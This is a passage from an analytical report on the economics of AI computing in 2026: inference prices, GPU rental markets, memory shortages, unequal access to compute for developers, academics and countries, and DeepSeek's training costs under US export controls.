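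Running the open model on a rented server might cost more or less than that. In mid-October 2026 an Nvidia H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so a server with eight of them costs $21.92 an hour. Suppose it can process 20,000 tokens a second, input and output together, or 72 million an hour. If customers use 30% of that capacity:

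cost per million tokens = $21.92 ÷ (72 × 0.3) ≈ $1.01

Someone also has to keep the server running. The table adds $100,000 a year for that.

| Share of capacity used | Server only, per million tokens | With staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.04 | $4.63 |
| 30% | $1.01 | $1.54 |
| 60% | $0.51 | $0.77 |
| 90% | $0.34 | $0.51 |

Including staff costs, the server is cheaper than the closed model once customers use about 19% of its capacity. But the hosted open model is cheaper than the server even when customers use 90% of that capacity. Most of the saving comes from choosing an open model rather than from running it in-house. Unlike most single deployers, a hosting company can fill its servers with requests from many customers.

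The result depends on market prices and heavily on the server's speed, which varies severalfold with the model and the length of the prompts. If closed models halved in price and the H100 cost $3.53 an hour, the median advertised rate in October, the server would need to be 44% busy to cost less than they do. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) describes this squeeze on companies that rent chips.

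Buying hardware makes sense only for steady, heavy use. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts the price of an eight-chip server at $200,000 to $320,000 and the wait at 6 to 12 months. The middle of that price range equals 16 months of rent at $2.74 per chip-hour, and buyers must also pay for power and cooling. GMI Cloud rents out chips and has a reason to make buying look unattractive, but the consultancy IntuitionLabs reports a similar break-even point of 18 to 24 months of near-constant use.

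### How fast capability has become cheaper

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. In December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model answered 53% correctly at $0.12 per million tokens. From similar comparisons, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on these questions had fallen by a factor of 40 per year. For other tests and levels of performance, the yearly drop ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900.

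Those rates probably overstate customers' savings, because they measure the price per token and newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the cost of running a whole test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and almost ten times as many models per test. They found that the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

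Prices fell at very different rates depending on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A company that uses AI for simple sorting or summarising may therefore have saved much less than the headline figures imply.

Models have also begun to use fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics, in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 got the same score eight months later with 5 million. The proportional saving in money could be larger or smaller, depending on each model's price per token.

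### Why bills rise anyway

Customers save money if they are content with last year's level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. A job that costs $100 today might cost $10 to $20 next year at the same quality, or $300 to $1,800 with the best model available then.

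Agents add to these costs. Hausfather's prompts to his coding agent used about 2.8 million tokens each on average. At a flat $2.50 per million tokens, such a prompt would cost $7, compared with about a tenth of a cent for a 500-token chat exchange. Nearly all of the agent's tokens were stored context that it reread, and some providers charge less for those. According to the forum post, only about one product in five offers this discount, which averages 66%.

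Tinder, the dating app, estimated in January 2026 that its AI use would cost about $1 million a year. By July the figure was $10 million, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. If the price Tinder paid per token halved over those six months, its token use grew about twentyfold.

Some of the growth was deliberate, as technology executives in early 2026 encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by July employers were finding that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

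### Usage limits and rising rents

Developers that run short of computing power can raise prices or ration it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic capped how much its subscribers could use Claude at peak hours and that customers also faced outages. OpenAI responded by promising to double its own usage limits. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much capacity.

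Lowering a usage cap can raise the price per token without changing the listed price. If a subscriber who used to reach the cap gets 20% fewer tokens for the same fee, each token costs 25% more. A business that has built a product on the model may suffer more from losing service when it reaches the cap than from the extra cost.

Those who rent chips directly faced a more visible shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by March 2026 providers had no on-demand capacity left for any type of GPU, and that customers had already booked everything due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, so it gains from interest in the market, but other measures also show rising rents. The September figures below come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the October figures come from EconoTimes.

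| Date | Type of price | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early August 2026 | Hourly cloud rental | $2.69 |
| Early September 2026 | Hourly cloud rental | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Actual deals | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

These rows don't form a single series. The two October figures differ by 29% in the same week, more than many of the monthly changes. It is still safe to conclude that the H100, a chip from 2022, cost more to rent in late 2026 than a year earlier. Before the shortage, most analysts expected its rental price to fall as newer chips arrived.

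The market for renting AI chips weakened in November. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, according to Parekh, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Yet Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, found prices fairly stable. Both accounts can be right, because the B200, a Blackwell chip, had fallen about 9% from its peak in early November on the index kept by Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, but at $8.92 an hour it still cost 40% more than three months earlier. SemiAnalysis reports a rise of only 20% over the same period, to $6.62.

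JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow by 43% in 2027. Whether that ends the shortage depends on how fast customers' use grows, and a few weeks of price cuts are too little evidence to tell.

### Long contracts and large deposits

When chips are scarce, providers can choose their customers. SemiAnalysis found that providers were asking for longer contracts and larger prepayments, and picking start and end dates to suit their own schedules. Some no longer rented out single servers. Half of the providers it asked for 64 chips of the H100's generation had none to rent.

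Providers prefer long contracts partly because of how they finance their equipment. A neo-cloud with a five-year customer can borrow against that customer's payments on good terms, as in the deals behind Anthropic's data centres. With a three-month contract, the provider bears the risk that rents will fall.

Large AI developers get their capacity first, typically in four- or five-year deals for tens of thousands of chips. They also renew their leases on old chips, which keeps those chips from smaller customers. By early 2026, smaller AI companies, which mostly rent for one to three years, were increasingly seeking contracts of more than four years. Some agreed to pay more than 20% in advance, which had been unusual for such long deals. For a small company that wants 64 H100s at $2.35 an hour each, one year costs $1.3 million. At that rate, a four-year contract with a 20% deposit would require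 more than $1 million upfront.

Before the November cuts, SpaceX charged small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for a Blackwell chip, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. The cuts removed that premium, so scarcity seems to have caused it, rather than the cost of serving small customers.

Between May and November 2026, the rent for a B200 rose 28% on the spot market but only 14% on two-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The smaller rise on long contracts suggests that the market expected the shortage to ease. A customer who signed for two years at the peak could end up paying more than competitors who waited.

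### The memory shortage

Analysts cited by the IEA expect the supply of high-bandwidth memory to limit chip makers' output through 2027. Ordinary memory, which every server needs, is scarce too. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned plans for new machines as a result.

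The number of AI agents that the available memory can support depends on the model. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. The shortage is therefore most severe for customers who insist on the largest models. Better hardware and software also increase the number of agents that can run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

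### Who has cut back or switched

Many businesses have found they don't need the largest models for most of their work. Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks current frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks, and Tinder has moved some users' requests to open-weight models. The telecoms company AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. At $2.50 per million tokens, its total usage would cost $41 million a year. If those percentages are shares of tokens and the 81% discount holds, moving from 40% to 70% would save another $10 million a year.

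Some companies use a cheap model first and an expensive one only when necessary. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, gives routine work to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 available for tasks that are too hard, according to 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. If the cheap model costs 19% as much as the expensive one and passes on a fifth of its tasks after a full attempt, the average cost falls by 61%, but it falls by only 1% if four-fifths are passed on.

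The same article describes an experiment in which Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had AI build a web browser from scratch. Using GPT-5.5 throughout cost just over $10,000, while combining Cursor's own model with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Cursor sells the cheaper option, and the price comparison means little unless the two browsers were equally good.

These examples show that switching is possible, but journalists tend to choose companies that are doing something new. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business in August 2026. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients were very interested but that he didn't yet see open models used at scale. Spending data give broader evidence of restraint. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies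 using AI most were also slowing their spending the most. Their use kept growing, so they were mainly paying less per token, not giving up on AI.

The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credits cheaper new closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as open models, with keeping costs under control. A company can therefore cut its bill without changing suppliers, and threatening to leave may be enough to get a discount.

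### Public bodies and poorer countries

These examples are all businesses, mostly American technology companies, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what schools, hospitals or governments will do. A public body may have to hold a tender before changing supplier, and data rules may limit which models and hosts it can use. A university with a one-year grant can't easily sign a four-year contract for chips.

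Users in poorer countries face a different problem, because developers generally set token prices in dollars. Someone who uses a million tokens a day at $2.50 per million spends about $910 a year. That is a minor expense for an American software company but more than the average yearly income in some of the poorest countries. A hosted open model at $0.48 per million would reduce the yearly cost to about $175. Falling prices for less capable models could therefore matter more to these users than the price of the best model. This calculation considers only affordability, not whether users have reliable electricity and internet access.

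### What the prices conceal

An average price can fall even if no seller charges less, because customers can switch to cheaper models. Suppose closed models cost $5 per million tokens and open ones $1. If the open models' share of tokens rises from 20% to 50%, the average price falls 29%, from $4.20 to $3. Ramp's figure may include a good deal of such switching. An index that follows the same products over time avoids this problem, but it leaves out the money customers save by switching.

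Published prices also leave out discounts. Pylon, which makes customer-service software, received about $1.6 million of free tokens from one AI supplier in the first seven months of 2026. A customer with that much credit may appear loyal to a model it would drop at full price.

Forrester, a research firm, argued in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that AI use was still partly subsidised and that public shareholders wouldn't tolerate this for long. Anthropic's later accounts only partly support the claim of a subsidy. In the first half of 2026, its customers as a group paid far more than the cost of running the models, but not enough to cover all of the research as well. A few heavy users on flat subscriptions may still have cost more than they paid.

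The margin on each token has probably narrowed since then. Parekh reports that between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that rented B200s at market rates and charged Anthropic's prices would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. By Epoch AI's figures, agent capacity grew only about 1.8 times as fast as computing power over a year. Anthropic rents much of its capacity at fixed rates, which protects it from part of the increase, but about half of its third-quarter compute bill was for short-term contracts. If margins stay narrow, customers will probably face tighter limits or smaller discounts before higher list prices.

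## Counts and surveys of who has computing power

The customers who face these limits compete for computing power with a few very large users. At the end of 2025, five frontier developers probably used around 40% of the world's AI computing power, while a typical academic researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four chips at a time. Access is clearly very unequal, even though the estimates for developers have wide margins of error and the best-known survey is small. The reasons for the inequality are harder to establish.

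### What the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of that power. In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five developers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
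|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how many of the chips sold by then were running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but a data centre can take weeks or months to install them. If the usual delay was three months, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers used 38% of them. If it was six months, 12 million were in operation and the share would be 51%, but the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, which brings the share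 down to about 47%.

The remaining AI computing power worldwide goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, research in fields such as biology and robotics, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

The five developers' share seems to be growing. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI counts 5.0 million sold by September 2024, so allowing for a three-month delay after sale, the share was about 29%.

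This growth can't continue for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

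### From gigawatts and sales to chips

Analysts compare chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison ignores memory and networking, so two fleets with the same total may perform differently.

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips in four steps:

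1. Start from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025.
2. Decide whether that figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% probability.
3. Divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. This is about 1.45 kilowatts for an H100 and 2.09 for the newer GB200.
4. Convert to H100-equivalents. A GB200 counts as 2.53.

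With 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI could power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it had only H100s, or 2.3 million if it had only GB200s. OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes the mix resembles that of Nvidia's sales.

Epoch AI also made a separate estimate of 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and typical rental prices. The two methods use different data, so their agreement is reassuring. They agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

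Google doesn't disclose how much power its AI laboratory uses, so the estimate for DeepMind starts from chip production and purchases:

4.98 million owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The last factor is largely guesswork. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, but it hasn't published DeepMind's share of either half. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share could be between 32% and 67%. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta doesn't report how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems behind its social networks.

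The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have spent less because it used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year.

The developers' totals also cover slightly different things. Anthropic's includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers, but OpenAI's probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its customers, which could raise the total by as much as 25%. The figures are therefore precise enough to show that OpenAI had several hundred thousand times as many chips as a typical academic, but not whether it had more than DeepMind.

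### Owners and users

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone had about a quarter.

The two measures differ because a chip that Anthropic rents from Google counts as Google's in the ownership figures and as Anthropic's in the usage figures. Hyperscalers also use many chips for purposes other than frontier AI.

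Figures on who uses computing power are a better guide to who can train a large model now, while figures on who owns it are a better guide to who could withhold capacity or raise its price when a contract ends. Ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI often credits a data centre to the technology company that runs it, although outside investors may own part of it or lenders may have a claim on it.

### Models by sector and size

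Another approach is to count the models produced with computing power, rather than the computing power itself. Stanford HAI's report for 2026 lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. The other two are in a mixed category, and there is no separate count for governments. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95.

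The list comes from Epoch AI's database, whose rules favour companies. A model can qualify by being widely used, highly cited, historically important, the best at some task or very expensive to train. An expensive model qualifies at once, while a cheap one from a university may need years to collect enough citations. This probably exaggerates the gap, but 87 to 1 is too large to come from the rules alone. Universities also contribute more than the count of one implies, since Tsinghua University in Beijing had a part in four of the 95 models, more than Meta.

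Outsiders couldn't reproduce most of these models with chips alone, because developers released 80 of them without the training code and only four with open-source code.

The picture is more encouraging when models are counted above a fixed amount of training computation. The first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many more notable models would pass that threshold under three sets of assumptions about investment and competition.

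| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's computation | 3 | 11 | 56 |

In the median case, hundreds of models pass the 2025 frontier by 2030, but only 11 models released in 2030 come close to that year's frontier. The projection assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years. A developer that reached 10²⁶ FLOP two years after the leader would therefore be using only about 5% as much computation as the leader's largest run at that point. If the largest runs have grown more slowly, as some of the cost evidence suggests, followers are closer to the leader.

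The thirty models may also come from fewer than thirty developers, since one company can release several. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $120 million to $560 million on H100-class chips. Epoch AI expects the computing power a dollar buys to grow about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the cost by about two-thirds in four years, but few universities could pay for such a run even then.

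### Surveys of academic researchers

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked academics which chips they could use and measured how long those chips would take to train known models. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, had trained it from scratch on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with better settings, four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days, using about a third of the chip time. Four H100s would need about 7,000 years to match Grok 4's training run.

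Later papers often quote figures from 2024 that appear to come from one survey, by Khandelwal and colleagues, of only about 50 people. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that 66% rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower and that only 10% could use the most advanced hardware. With so few respondents, the 85% could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, even if the sample was random.

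*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger study, reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations, and computing power tended to be greater where national funding was higher. But the study found no strong link between computing power and whether authors worked at a university or a company. This may be because companies publish few details about their largest models, so the papers leave out much of industry's advantage.

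*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers papers from leading conferences on language processing. The conclusion in its title is compatible with Hao's result, because more computing power can raise citations on average without guaranteeing them for any one paper. Neither study's sample of papers can include projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips.

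Besiroglu and colleagues, in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), found that teams made up only of academics had become less common in the fields that need the most computing power, especially in research on large general-purpose models. Academics may have been priced out of these fields, or companies may have hired them away.

An earlier survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle for most researchers. Respondents who couldn't pursue a project more often blamed a lack of talented people. Academics spent less on computing than researchers in industry but reported using similar amounts of hardware. They were also more likely to say that their needs were growing faster than their access. Developers' training budgets have multiplied since the survey, so these findings may no longer hold.

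Researchers in poorer countries have far less computing power than those in rich ones. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* relays an estimate that only 5% of African AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex work, while the rest rely on limited free tools. It also reports that they wait six days to try out a change that takes 30 minutes in the richest countries, which is almost 300 times as long.

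### Where the chips are

Cloud companies publish which types of chip customers can rent in each location, so researchers can map access by country. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu did this for nine companies with about 70% of the world market. They found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries offered accelerators. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with accelerators, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

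An earlier study, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), divided countries into three groups: a "Compute North" that can train models, a "Compute South" that can mainly run them, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud accelerators. People in Compute Desert countries can still rent accelerators abroad, but they may get slower responses, and their governments have less control over the machines.

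These maps show where a type of chip is available but not how many there are. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a similar map, puts each location in a tier according to the best chip on offer. A site with a few A100s, a chip from 2020, can therefore rank as high as one with 100,000 of Nvidia's latest. The choice of measure changes how China compares with the United States:

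| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Stanford HAI |
| Cloud regions with accelerators | 26 | 22 | ITPro |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of world AI computing power owned by its companies | over 70% | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

The last row is the best measure of computing power, though it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or obtain despite US export controls. By one estimate, more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. That many H100s would add only about half a percentage point to China's share. The US figure covers only the five hyperscalers, so the true US share is higher.

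A country can also host data centres without controlling them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask three questions about each country: how much AI computing is on its territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplies the chips. Across the nine cloud providers they studied, only the United States, China and a few European countries had domestic data centres run by their own companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so nearly every country still depended on an American supplier.

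### Public computing programmes

Several governments now provide computing power to researchers. The largest US effort, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), gives academics access to chips, data and models. It began as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, a guide for applicants, reports that 13 federal agencies and 28 industry partners took part, and that the programme is moving to a permanent operations centre.

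Microsoft contributed $20 million of cloud credits, and other partners contribute too. At the October 2026 H100 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, Microsoft's credits would buy 7.3 million chip-hours, enough to run about 830 H100s for a year. That is slightly less than the Allen Institute used to develop Olmo 3 and about 3% of what Grok 4's final training run used.

Europe's AI factories combine public supercomputers with help for researchers and start-ups. One of them uses JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost 20 times as many.

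Public programmes of this size can make a large difference to ordinary research, though they can't support a frontier developer. The 830 chips would give about 200 researchers four each for a year, doubling what a typical respondent had in 2024. But the benefits may not reach the researchers with the least computing power. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*.

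### Cost and other barriers

Unequal access to computing power doesn't by itself prove that high costs caused it. Cost is the simplest explanation for why universities don't train frontier models, since one final training run can cost more than $100 million. But a university with that much money would also need engineers who know how to run such a large system, and it might prefer to fund hundreds of smaller projects.

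In China, export controls have also limited access to computing power. Official sales of Nvidia chips there paused after the US government tightened its rules, and Chinese companies could not get around the pause just by paying more. At many universities, researchers wait days or weeks for shared machines, and the application process favours institutions that already have technical staff. Free chips would help these researchers less if they still had to apply the same way.

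The link between computing power and citations also has more than one possible explanation. More chips may lead to better papers, but successful researchers also find it easier to get grants, and therefore chips. A public programme with more good applicants than it can support could separate these effects by choosing among them at random, then comparing the later work of recipients and non-recipients.

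## Cases of developers catching up, renting out capacity or dropping out

A few companies have stayed within months of the best AI models despite high costs, but several well-funded start-ups have given up training large models, partly because of the expense. Owning a lot of chips isn't enough to lead. xAI, for example, built some of the world's largest AI data centres and now rents capacity to a competitor.

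### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually precise training cost, based on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training stage | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
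| Tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time on many tests. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

The chip-hours are believable. Based on the model's published size and training data, I estimate that the main training stage took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the chip-hours gives an average of 343 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 35% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 17% in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that V3 mostly used.

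But the $5.576 million is a small part of the cost of creating V3. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which would cost about $82 million at $40,000 each. The tuning stage was cheap partly because V3 learned to reason from a model in the R1 series, and the total doesn't include the cost of training that model. If the final run took 10% to 23% of research compute, the range that Denain and Wu found at three other developers, V3's research compute would have cost $24 million to $56 million.

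### How V3 used so little computation

V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Most of its 671 billion parameters are divided into many small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of these, so each token uses just 37 billion parameters. Using all 671 billion for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation and raised the cost of the main training stage to about $97 million. Such a model would probably have been better, though, so the saving at equal quality was smaller than 18-fold.

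Mixture-of-experts models waste chip time if too many tokens go to the same experts, because the chips that hold the others have to wait. After every training step, DeepSeek made overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underused ones slightly more likely. Older methods penalised the model for uneven use, which could make its answers worse.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast and store them in half the memory. Rounding errors can build up, so DeepSeek used more precise numbers for the most sensitive steps. It also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated. This was particularly useful on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

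### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so its main training stage took about three times as much computation as V3's. At V3's cost per operation, that stage would have cost about $16 million.

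V4's design also reduces the computation and memory needed for long tasks, which is especially useful for agents. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% as much computation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored context.

In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that V4.1-Flash outscored two American models, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Opus 5 from Anthropic, on some tests. OpenAI had released the newer GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. An October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, finishes tasks faster and writes shorter answers, according to company posts cited in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

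DeepSeek, the developer best known for cheap training, now needs billions of dollars to keep up. It used to say it had enough money and didn't want outside investors. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reports that it raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) in June 2026, including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. That is more than a thousand times V3's published training cost. DeepSeek then increased the target for a second round from 50 billion yuan to more than 100 billion. It also raised its prices in August and began to charge more at peak hours.

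### Export controls as an experiment

US export controls restricted the chips that Chinese developers could buy but not those available to their American rivals. The controls therefore resemble a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects one group and not another.

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which the US banned a year later, and then with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The US later restricted the H20 too, then loosened some of its rules.

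Chinese developers adapted both by designing more efficient models and by getting chips in other ways. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek's competitors relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented abroad. DeepSeek was under more pressure to show that Chinese chips could work. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek lost money and staff as a result, and that the pressure probably led to a failed training run that delayed V4 by months.

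Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its processors were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. TMTPost says that DeepSeek had used Huawei's chips only to run finished models, and that V5, planned for 2027, will be the first model it trains on them from the start. US officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

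Because of smuggling and foreign rentals, the controls didn't fully separate the two groups. The groups also differed in revenue and state support. Chinese developers earn far less, so many would have bought fewer chips than OpenAI even without the controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that state funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

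Chinese developers still trained strong models despite the controls, which seem to have had more effect on how many people could use those models. When DeepSeek previewed V4-Pro, it acknowledged that it didn't have enough chips to offer the model to most customers. A developer can train one model on a few thousand chips over several months, but it needs many more to serve a large number of customers at once.

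### How far behind open-weight models are

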